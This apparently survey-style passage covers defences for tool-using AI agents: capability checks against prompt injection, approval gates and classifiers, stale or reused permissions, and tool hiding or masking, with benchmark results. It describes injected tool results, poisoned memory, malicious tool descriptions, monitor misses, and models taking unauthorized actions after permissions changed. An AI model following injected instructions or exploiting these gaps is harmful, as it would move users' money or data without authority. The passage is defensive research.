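A plan made this early can omit a legitimate step. When the agent proposes a call that no capability covers, another isolated model reviews it and may grant a new capability limited to that call's arguments. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as usual.

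Li and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and attack | Attack success without ToolFence | With it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, injected tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB, injected results and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox, malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
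| AgentLAB, attacks spread over long tasks | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The loss on AgentDojo is about two of its 97 tasks. CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks the origin of all data in a special interpreter, also stopped every attack there, but its agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

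The researchers also switched off individual parts of the defence, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% without the check on arguments. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed attack success, but it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed by an agent with no defence.

In another test, the full set of checks accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, the check on its source passed. That kind of check can't detect that somebody has deceived the user. The bank would need an independent record, such as a list of verified payees.

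In AgentLAB, attackers spread an instruction across several records until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes grants permissions that are too broad. Letting a model grant permissions brings back part of the problem that the early plan was meant to solve. An operator could let the reviewer grant access only to tools that read data, and send proposed payments to a person for approval.

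### AgentCap: a token for each call

ToolFence derives its capabilities from each request. In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), the developer instead writes a policy for the application, and the software issues a signed token for each call that satisfies the policy. A gateway in front of the tools refuses any call without a valid token. Each token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and number of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for send_money allows one payment within 30 seconds.

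The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent isn't suspended.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue.
3. The protected arguments have acceptable sources.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The session holds valid tokens for all prerequisite capabilities.
7. The new token wouldn't create a forbidden combination.

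The declared purpose only ties the token to one of the uses the policy allows. It is not evidence of good intent, because the model itself declares it.

For argument checks, the developer labels the user's instruction and selected application fields as trusted, and free text from tools as untrusted. AgentCap rejects a protected argument, such as a payment recipient, if its value appears only in untrusted content. This rule is coarser than ToolFence's. If the developer labels the bill file as untrusted, AgentCap rejects the legitimate payment too. If the file is labeled as trusted, AgentCap accepts its account number for any payment that passes the other checks.

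AgentCap also lets an agent pass a token to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and the passed token can't allow more calls or last longer than the original. An agent without a refund token can still ask the refund agent to pay, so the refund agent has to check such requests itself.

By default, the trust score starts at 0.8, and each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7. After three such calls it is 0.27, and AgentCap suspends the agent. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for send_money, so a single refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block even legitimate payments. A normal call closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 normal calls to return to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop payments by provoking a refusal.

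| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without AgentCap | With it | Loss of ordinary tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 |

Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and measured the InjecAgent losses on only 51 ordinary tasks, so a loss of 11.7 points is six tasks. They wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool schemas and the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the tests. The policies contain no rules about particular attacks. But a company's customers will ask for things that nobody described in advance, so the loss of legitimate work could be larger than in the tests.

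Some attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from unlabelled fields.

### LeanGuard: trusted records and formal policies

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In an example similar to the shop example, a tool result contains an injected note, and the agent tries to charge the price difference of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

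Neither fact comes from the conversation. Before each decision, the software takes a snapshot of the company's database and consults its own journal of earlier calls. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence. The policy can refer to the past in three ways. It can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since an earlier event. LeanGuard allows a call only if

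at least one permit applies ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ no check produced an error

The last condition matters when data is missing. Without it, a rule such as "the account is not blocked" could pass because the software failed to find the account.

A confirmation covers one exact proposal: the action, its arguments, the resource, the state of the database and the details shown to the customer. It can be used only once. A customer who confirms an exchange for one jacket has not authorized a different jacket or a second exchange.

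Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history, but not that the policy itself is right. A model drafted the rules from the companies' written policies and people corrected them, and the proof would hold even if they had left out or misread a clause. The proof also assumes that the snapshot is accurate and that every consequential call passes through LeanGuard.

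On τ²-bench, five Qwen models without a guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason. When it also gave the agent the violated rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks, which are placed in the user's instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks in outside content from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had granted permission only to read, with no way to obtain approval for a change, so most tasks that required a change had to fail. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, about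 75% succeeded with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The results therefore measure the effect of making an agent read-only, and provide little evidence of how well the confirmation mechanism separates good changes from bad ones.

τ²-bench does use confirmations, but a model played the part of the trusted confirmation screen. It read the proposal and the conversation and decided whether the customer had agreed. When the researchers examined conversations that a judge model had flagged, they found some in which this simulated screen had produced incorrect confirmations. The step from "yes, go ahead" in a chat to a consent record lies outside the proof. A shop can avoid the interpretation by showing the customer the exact change with a button to confirm it, though it then has to ask how carefully people read before they press the button.

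### How much a human approval proves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) gives 97%, based on figures from August 2026. Most requests are probably routine, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

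Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives better evidence from a controlled test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier judges each tool call, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

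The classifier stopped 800 commands that people approved, and people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier's 937.

These figures show how little a click can add as evidence. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the chance that a person approves a dangerous one, and a the chance that the person approves a harmless one. Then

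P(dangerous | approved) = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × a)

Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. With m = 0.864, as in the test, and a = 1, an approved request has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous. A state rule that treats the click as proof of safety would thus carry almost the same risk as one that requires no approval. With the classifier's m of 0.11 and the same a, the chance would be 0.11%.

The comparison has limits. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the test. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They had no production data of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands more freely than at work. The reported catch rates also don't measure how many harmless commands each side would have stopped, and a classifier that refused everything would score 100%.

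Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」*, a Japanese news report, Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

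The classifier also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on synthetic examples designed to find gaps. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, partly because the classifier didn't check file edits. Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves, such as those to production systems.

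A classifier can't replace the shop's manager, because it has no authority to spend the shop's money. It can judge whether a refund looks normal, so its verdict may block issue_refund, but it must not set amount_approved.

A manager who approves a few refunds a day may be more attentive than a programmer facing dozens of requests an hour. ITmedia reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably requests for a better plan, but people seem to examine a whole proposal more closely than a single step. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) warn that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad increases to get on with their work. They propose giving the agent a penalty that rises with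 repeated requests, but they haven't tested this yet.

The shop can therefore ask for approval only when money is about to move, and show the manager the order, the amount and any earlier refunds from its own database rather than the agent's summary. It can also check its managers as Anthropic's vendor checked the testers, by occasionally inserting an invented refund that breaks the policy and blocking the payment even if the manager approves it. If managers approve most of these, the shop should stop accepting their approval alone as evidence for large refunds and add an independent check.

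## Keeping permissions current

A manager's genuine approval can be out of date by the time the shop's agent acts on it, because the order may change between the software's check of the facts and the dispatcher's running of the call. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. The gap may last a second or two if the model acts at once, or hours if the call waits for a person.

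Four kinds of event can make a permission wrong to use. The examples are invented.

| Case | Refund example | What the dispatcher has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | After the manager's approval, the customer's bank reverses the card payment, so the customer already has the money | The facts behind the approval |
| Somebody revoked the permission | The manager learns that the customer sent back a different kettle and withdraws the approval | The approval's current status |
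| The permission outlived its phase | The agent may issue refunds while a complaint is open. The customer accepts a replacement and the complaint closes, but the agent can still pay | Whether the complaint is still open |
| The agent used a one-time permission twice | The payment goes through, the reply gets lost, and the agent pays again under the same approval | Whether the approval is unused |

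Such failures have occurred in real products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 5 of them, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the software executed something the approval didn't cover. A permission therefore has to be tied to an exact call as well as to a time.

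The model can't be relied on to notice when an authorization no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks where this had happened. Without a signal of the change, all five mostly took the unauthorized action, even when they could have discovered the change by rereading the record.

### Estimating how fast a permission ages

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that at least one has arrived t hours after the check is

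P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With one relevant change an hour, the results are as follows.

| Age of the permission | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is outdated | 1.7% | 8% | 15% | 39% | 63% |

At this rate, an approval used at the end of the shop's ten-minute limit would be outdated about 15% of the time. Keeping the risk below 1% would require a limit of 36 seconds. If an order changes only once a week on average, the risk after ten minutes is 0.1%, and the limit is stricter than it needs to be. An operator needs a rough idea of how often orders change before choosing an expiry time.

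The formula is unreliable when changes aren't random. A customer who asks the shop for a refund may be calling the bank at the same time, so changes are more common in the orders the agent is handling. An attacker can wait for the approval and then change the record. The formula also assumes that an outdated permission stays outdated, but a value close to a limit may cross it and then cross back.

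*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) gives evidence of the last problem from five simulators of systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Each system has a check that approves or rejects an action before the system applies it, though none is a tool-using agent. The researchers replayed recorded actions to see whether the same check would give a different result a few simulation steps later.

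In two of the systems, the verdict differed in about 48% of cases after one step and in about the same share after eight. Given 48% after one step, the exponential formula predicts more than 99% after eight. The verdicts were probably switching back and forth. If so, cutting the age limit from eight steps to one would hardly help. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, much more slowly than the formula predicts.

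Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent speed of change

Suppose the shop's agent may refund at most £1,000 a day. If the day's total stands at £940 and has been rising by £10 a minute, an approval that depends on that total stays valid for about 6 minutes. If the total were £400, the approval would stay valid for an hour.

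Without this rule, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals that were right when given had become wrong eight steps later, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it. The researchers measured the effect on performance only in the sensor network, where the average reward stayed at −960 with the rule but fell to −1,200 with a fixed age limit. The estimate can't predict a sudden jump, and it doesn't apply to yes-or-no facts such as whether the manager has withdrawn an approval.

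Shraga and colleagues count an approval's age from the moment the software observed the facts behind it. This matters when a person is slow to answer. If the shop's manager opens a request at 10:00 and approves it at 10:25, the approval already counts as 25 minutes old because it relies on facts observed at 10:00.

### Changes between two tool calls

Race conditions are possible in many ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined the 66 user tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of these, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. They labelled the tasks by hand from the reference solutions, so the count shows how many tasks allow a race, not how often one does harm.

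They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, now an old model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that stopped risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tool descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.

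The third countermeasure fused two calls into one tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second. In a simulated Slack workspace, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The researchers had judged 55 of 66 plans vulnerable, far more than 12%, so the starting figure may count only the races the monitor could detect. A monitor that catches 14% of the 55 would flag about 8 of the 66 runs, or 12%.

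Fusing is the most promising of the three, but it works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two calls. It also only narrows the gap. To close it, the service that makes the change has to check and act in one atomic operation, which other software can't interrupt. Agents that operate a web browser face the same problem within a single step, because the page can change between the agent choosing a button and clicking it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this version of the problem, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers can exploit it in ten open-source browser agents.

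### Revoked permissions and changed resources

A dispatcher that handles cancelled permissions correctly may still act on outdated ones. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* with a coding agent that ran several sessions on the same files. Session 1 read a file and queued a change for approval. Session 2 then got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. When the software released session 1's change, the dispatcher checked the user, file path, operation and permission version. Every check passed because nobody had revoked the first approval, and the dispatcher overwrote session 2's work. Only one live run reached this situation, and the overwrite occurred in that run.

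The dispatcher needs two separate rules:

- If somebody has revoked the permission, refuse the call.
- If the resource has changed since the version recorded in the permission, refuse the call, even though the permission is still in force.

The researchers then built 300 test cases. In 160, another session had changed the file after the approval. In the other 140, the approval was for the current version. A dispatcher without the second rule applied all 300 changes, overwriting newer work 160 times. With the rule, it blocked those 160 and applied the other 140. In a separate simulation of 4,000 cases, the rule prevented all 1,502 overwrites and blocked no valid changes.

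Zhang and colleagues argue that a time limit can't replace comparing versions. A short limit rejects approvals that a person has considered carefully, and a long one lets through changes made within seconds of the approval. The dispatcher also has to compare versions as part of the write itself, because otherwise another session can save the file between the comparison and the write.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

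An agent often needs a resource for only one part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives coding agents permissions and later withdraws them. In the main example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one source file, which also requires changing a second file.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests the second file. A rule written for the task allows this, so PORTICO creates a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant.
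3. Before every turn, PORTICO computes the agent's permissions afresh from the starting set and the grants that are still open.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant. The handle disappears from the model's tools, and PORTICO refuses any call that still uses it.

Only a trusted event, such as a test the monitor ran itself or a person's decision, can close or renew a grant. The model's own claim that it has finished doesn't count as one.

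Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. In six scripted cases where the late attempt was a forbidden write, PORTICO stopped every write and the other version carried them all out. The late attempts were part of the test design, so the results show that withdrawing permissions works, but not how often an agent would misuse a permission that was never withdrawn.

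The restriction prevented agents from finishing some legitimate work. On one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. In another set of runs on real code, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some runs failed because a grant closed too early and no trusted event could reopen it. The shop would face the same problem if a customer accepted a replacement and then changed their mind. Reopening the complaint in the shop's own system should let the agent request a refund again.

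RACG, the gating method described earlier, never removes a fact from its state, so it would need an addition of this kind. The simplest is to check each time whether the complaint is open instead of storing the answer.

### One decision, one use

An agent can use a one-time permission twice even without an attack, as with the payment timeout described earlier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes wrapping the tool in a small program that checks for the intended result and allows a retry only if the result is missing. This improved reliability without changing the model.

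Single-use tokens can fail to stop an agent from repeating an action. The software refuses a used token, but when the agent rewords its request slightly, the software issues a new token for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested 4,036 such repeated requests. Ordinary single-use tokens blocked reuse of the original token but allowed a new one, and the action ran again.

The remedy is to record the use against the person's decision. In the shop, the manager's approval has a number, and every token issued under it carries that number. Once the dispatcher has paid a refund under approval 817, a new token for that approval can't be used to pay another. If the customer is entitled to a second refund, the manager has to approve it separately.

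### Rechecking when the call takes effect

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) and CONTINUITY combine these checks and run them immediately before an action takes effect. Shu binds each authorization to the exact action and the facts that justified it, and allows it to be used only once. Shu took 10,302 tool calls that agents had proposed on AgentDojo and used a program to change the circumstances after authorization. The changes made 4,403 calls invalid and left 5,899 valid.

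| What the software checks | Invalid calls it executed, of 4,403 | Valid calls it executed, of 5,899 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only at authorization | 4,403 | 5,899 |
| Only the action, at execution | 2,665 | 5,899 |
| Only the authorization and its circumstances, at execution | 1,719 | 5,899 |
| Both, at execution | 0 | 5,899 |

The early check fails completely because the test was designed so that every change came after it. Comparing the two partial checks is therefore more informative. Each misses the changes that the other detects.

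If the rules allow an injected call when the model proposes it, they will usually still allow it when it is rechecked a moment later. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time both with and without Shu's mechanism.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) also follows the authorization through every component that handles the request. Just before an action takes effect, the software rechecks the caller, the exact action, the current policy, any revocation, the expiry time and whether the permit is unused. Each permit carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. If the software has already acted on a key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

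Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, tested CONTINUITY against 2,560 attacks they had written, and none caused a harmful effect. The attacks were variations on 32 kinds of fault in four domains, and the tests didn't use a language model. When the researchers switched off replay protection, attacks succeeded in 8 of the 128 combinations of fault and domain. Switching off either the revocation check or the check for a current policy let attacks succeed in 4.

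Shu ran *Boundary-State Control* on the same suite, and 25% of the attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited things that Shu's authorization didn't record, such as where a value came from or a second route to the same effect, and a recheck protects only the facts it includes.

### A procedure for the refund

The shop can apply these results in five steps.

1. When the manager approves a refund, the approval system adds the tool, the facts the decision relied on, an expiry time and a decision number to the signed entry described earlier.
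2. When the dispatcher receives issue_refund, it checks the call against this entry and reads the current facts from their original sources.
3. In a single database transaction, it confirms that the approval is in force and unused, reserves it, and locks the order against other refunds. Two simultaneous calls then can't both succeed.
4. It sends the payment with the decision number as the idempotency key.
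5. It marks the approval as used if the payment succeeds. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation and looks up the payment.

The dispatcher runs the call only if

arguments match ∧ facts still hold ∧ not revoked ∧ not expired ∧ unused

The shop's database transaction can't include the customer's bank, so a reversal could still arrive between steps 3 and 4. Only the payment provider can guard against this, by refusing to refund a payment the bank has already reversed. The shop should check that its provider does this. Zheng and Yang kept all their records in memory, where atomic updates are easy, and warn that real providers have their own rules for retries and partial failures.

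The shop also has to decide what happens to a refund in progress when its permission lapses. Santos-Grueiro requires the software either to process the withdrawal of permission before the action takes effect or to check the permission again immediately before then, so the dispatcher can stop a payment that hasn't gone out. If the payment has gone out but no answer has arrived, the dispatcher should start nothing new and wait for the outcome. If the customer has already received the money, a person has to decide whether to ask for it back.

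A system must therefore keep track of a permission after cancelling it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three successive moments: when the permission is cancelled, when all outstanding reports have arrived, and when the software can safely reuse the resources. They derived this distinction from cancelled data transfers in AI servers and didn't test it separately. For the shop, it means keeping the approval record and the lock on the order until the payment provider has answered.

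### Latency, repeated approvals and refused calls

The checks take little time. Shu's mechanism took a median of 87 microseconds in memory and 21.1 milliseconds when it saved each use to permanent storage. CONTINUITY took 7.2 milliseconds for the whole process, excluding network and storage delays. Both mechanisms took much less than the 1.7 seconds between calls in Lilienthal and Hong's tests. Reading current facts from other systems will probably take longer than checking them.

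Asking a manager to repeat an approval is a greater burden than having the software reread a record. If approvals expire after ten minutes, a manager may have to approve the same refund twice because the customer was slow to reply, and people examine requests less carefully as the number grows. The software can reread the delivery date or the payment status without involving the manager. A short expiry is therefore useful mainly when an approval depends on something the software can't reread, such as the manager's judgement that the customer's story is plausible.

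A recheck can also refuse legitimate calls if it reacts to changes that don't matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to promote a data snapshot that must first pass validation. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A check of the version number refuses the promotion in both cases, while a check of the facts that govern promotion can refuse it only when validation has failed. Similarly, an early design by Shu refused valid calls because another component had replaced an internal identifier without changing the authorization.

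Suppose that each of the shop's orders receives five harmless updates an hour, such as tracking messages, and one relevant change. Ten minutes after approval, a version check would reject 1 − e^(−6 × 10/60), or 63%, of the refunds, although only 15% of the approvals would be outdated. The shop should therefore check the facts listed in its refund policy instead. A version check is better when a call replaces a whole file or record, because the call would overwrite any newer content.

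## Hiding a tool, masking it or refusing the call

Suppose the shop's software determines that issue_refund isn't admissible yet. It can hide the tool by leaving its description out of the prompt. It can mask the tool by keeping the description but preventing the model from generating the call. Or it can let the model make the call and have the dispatcher refuse it.

| Method | What the model can tell | What an attacker can still try | Effect on the prompt |
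|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Nothing about the tool, so the agent may tell a customer that the shop gives no refunds | Name the tool in planted text and hope that the dispatcher runs it | Fewer tokens, but a change during the task usually loses the cache |
| Mask | The tool exists, but not why it is unavailable | Steer the model to other tools, or put harmful arguments into permitted calls | All descriptions stay, and the cache can survive |
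| Refuse | The tool exists, and the refusal can give the reason | Propose many calls and learn the rules from the refusals | All descriptions stay, and each refusal adds text and another request |

Hiding and most masking work on tool names. If a manager has approved a refund for order 4471 and the model generates a call to issue_refund for order 4417, the tool name is correct and only the argument is wrong. The software can reliably detect this error only by checking the finished call.

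### Hidden tools that still run

Hiding a tool is a security boundary only if the dispatcher also refuses calls to it. The program mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run software together), and its operators could limit it to read-only tools, non-destructive tools or a list of their own. According to OSV's *CVE 2026 46519*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 3.6.0 applied these settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when it called one, so any client that knew a tool's name could run it. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

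This kind of flaw is easy to miss in ordinary use because a model rarely calls a hidden tool. An operator can test for it by sending the dispatcher a call to a hidden tool without using a model. To prevent it, the program should use the same rule to build the list and to check each call, and should apply the rule again when the call arrives, since the facts may have changed.

### The cost of changing the list

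Vendors save the results of processing a prompt so that the next request can reuse them. This prompt caching covers only the unchanged beginning of the prompt, and both Anthropic and OpenAI place the tool definitions near the start. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* states that changing a definition invalidates the whole cache, including the instructions and the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to keep definitions, their order and their schemas stable, and to vary which tools the model may call.

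This advice is important because of how caching is priced. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the normal input price for the shortest lifetime, and cache reads at 0.1 times. OpenAI charges the same multiples for most of its recent models, and half as much for reads on some of the newest.

Suppose the shop's prompt contains 8 tool descriptions of 200 tokens each, 2,000 tokens of instructions and 8,000 tokens of conversation, all cached. The table gives the input cost of the next request, in tokens at the normal price. It ignores the text that any step would add.

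| Change | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a restriction through OpenAI's allowed_tools | 11,600 × 0.1 | 1,160 |
| The dispatcher refuses a call with a 100-token message | 11,600 × 0.1 + 100 × 1.25 | 1,285 |
| The program changes Anthropic's tool_choice setting | 3,600 × 0.1 + 8,000 × 1.25 | 10,360 |
| The program cuts the list from 8 tools to 1 | 10,200 × 1.25 | 12,750 |

Removing seven tool descriptions saves 1,400 tokens but makes the request about 11 times as expensive. Refusing a call adds one request and that call's output tokens, but is still far cheaper.

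The setting tool_choice, which can force or forbid tool calls, is a form of masking. On Anthropic's platform, changing it keeps the tools and instructions cached but not the conversation. OpenAI recommends setting it to "none" when the model should call no tools, but a user on OpenAI's forum complains of losing the entire cache after changing the setting (*Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*). This is a single unverified complaint, but it is a good reason to check the cached token count the vendor reports.

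Shortening a longer list can be worthwhile if the conversation continues long enough. If the shop cut its list from 40 tools to 8 in the middle of this conversation, the change would cost an extra 12,700 tokens at once and save 640 on each later request. The savings would cover the initial cost after about 20 more requests. The shop should therefore select tools by relevance before the first request, when there is no cache to lose.

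Adding a tool disrupts the cache less than removing one. Both vendors append tools found through tool search to the end of the context, which leaves the cached part unchanged. OpenAI also lets the developer's program append tools according to its own logic, so the shop could add issue_refund once the approval exists.

### Microsoft's and Salesforce's controls

Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* describes how developers can hide and check tools in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. With progressive exposure, a tool can add or remove other tools while the agent is running. In Microsoft's example, the agent starts with get_record, which adds update_record after fetching a record. The feature is experimental and available only in Python.

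A change to the tool list takes effect at the next request to the model. If the model's last response contains several calls, the framework runs all of them before that request. Suppose the shop's issue_refund tool removes itself from the list after issuing a refund. If one response contains two refund calls, both will still run unless another check stops the second.

Microsoft provides such a check through middleware, a function that runs between the model's request and the tool. It can read the arguments and return a message to the model instead of running the tool. The sample middleware compares the record to be updated with the last one the model fetched. If they differ, it returns a message that identifies both records and instructs the model to fetch the right one first.

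A shop shouldn't copy the sample's practice of keeping the last record's identifier in a global variable. If one process serves several customers, a record fetched for one could satisfy the check for another. The variable also keeps its value from one run to the next, whereas the framework resets the list of tools at the start of each run. An operator should store such facts separately for each conversation and recompute the list of tools from them.

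Salesforce offers a simpler form of hiding in Agent Script, its language for defining agents. As Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* explains, a developer can attach an "available when" condition to an action, which is Salesforce's term for a tool. This example is close to the shop's refund:

```
create_return: @actions.create_return
  available when @variables.order_return_eligible == True
    and @variables.order_id != None
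```

The same condition can hide a subagent, a part of the agent with its own instructions and actions. In another example, only verified customers can reach the subagent for orders or, during business hours, the one that hands them over to a person. Salesforce warns that the model can call any available action, even if the instructions don't mention it, so a condition that is too loose exposes the action.

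The return example also reduces a drawback of hiding. Its instructions mention create_return and tell the agent to explain why an order isn't eligible, so the agent can still give that explanation while the action is hidden. But the condition checks eligibility and the order number separately. If a customer asks about an eligible order and then switches to another, the program has to recalculate order_return_eligible, or the old value will allow a return for the new order.

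### Feedback in text and masking of tokens

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) compared refusal with masking under the same rules. Their software uses Claude Opus 5 once to translate a company manual into formal rules. At runtime, ordinary code checks every proposed call against the rules and the earlier calls. A second model only converts requests and free-text tool results into labels the code can read.

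The first variant, the prompt shield, refuses a forbidden call and returns text with the violated rule and a permitted call. When a call is allowed but part of the task remains, the shield adds a reminder to the call's result. It also refuses the agent's attempt to finish while required steps are missing, up to a set number of calls.

The second variant, the token shield, also changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token of a call. The names book_flight and book_train start with the same tokens, so the shield blocks a token only when every name it could lead to is forbidden. It also raises the probability of tokens that belong to a useful next call:

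new probability ∝ old probability + 0.5 × b

The counter b starts at 1 and grows by 1 at each step where the agent doesn't make the call. If a useful token has a probability of 10% and the shield blocks nothing else, the first boost raises it to 0.6/1.5, or 40%. After two steps without the call, the boost raises it to 1.6/2.5, or 64%.

The token shield can block particular argument values, such as business class in a flight booking. But it handles each argument separately, so two values that are allowed individually could still form a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore checks every finished call, even after masking.

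The table shows how often all five attempts at a task succeeded. Anand and colleagues report the results without a shield twice, and the first column of percentages gives both values where they differ.

| Model | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Company operations | 0% or 6% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patient care in a fictional setting | 7% or 21% | 9% | 42% |
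| Llama 3.1 8B | Retail | 5% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 20% or 34% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Company operations | 60% or 62% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Patient care in a fictional setting | 53% or 56% | 65% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Retail | 21% or 39% | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Airline | 50% or 52% | 64% | 55% |

Llama 3.1 benefited more from masking because it often ignored the text. In one task, it had to check the inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. The prompt shield refused the call to give food and suggested checking the inventory, but Llama called other tools, tried to give the food again and never treated the patient. With masking, it checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the treatment.

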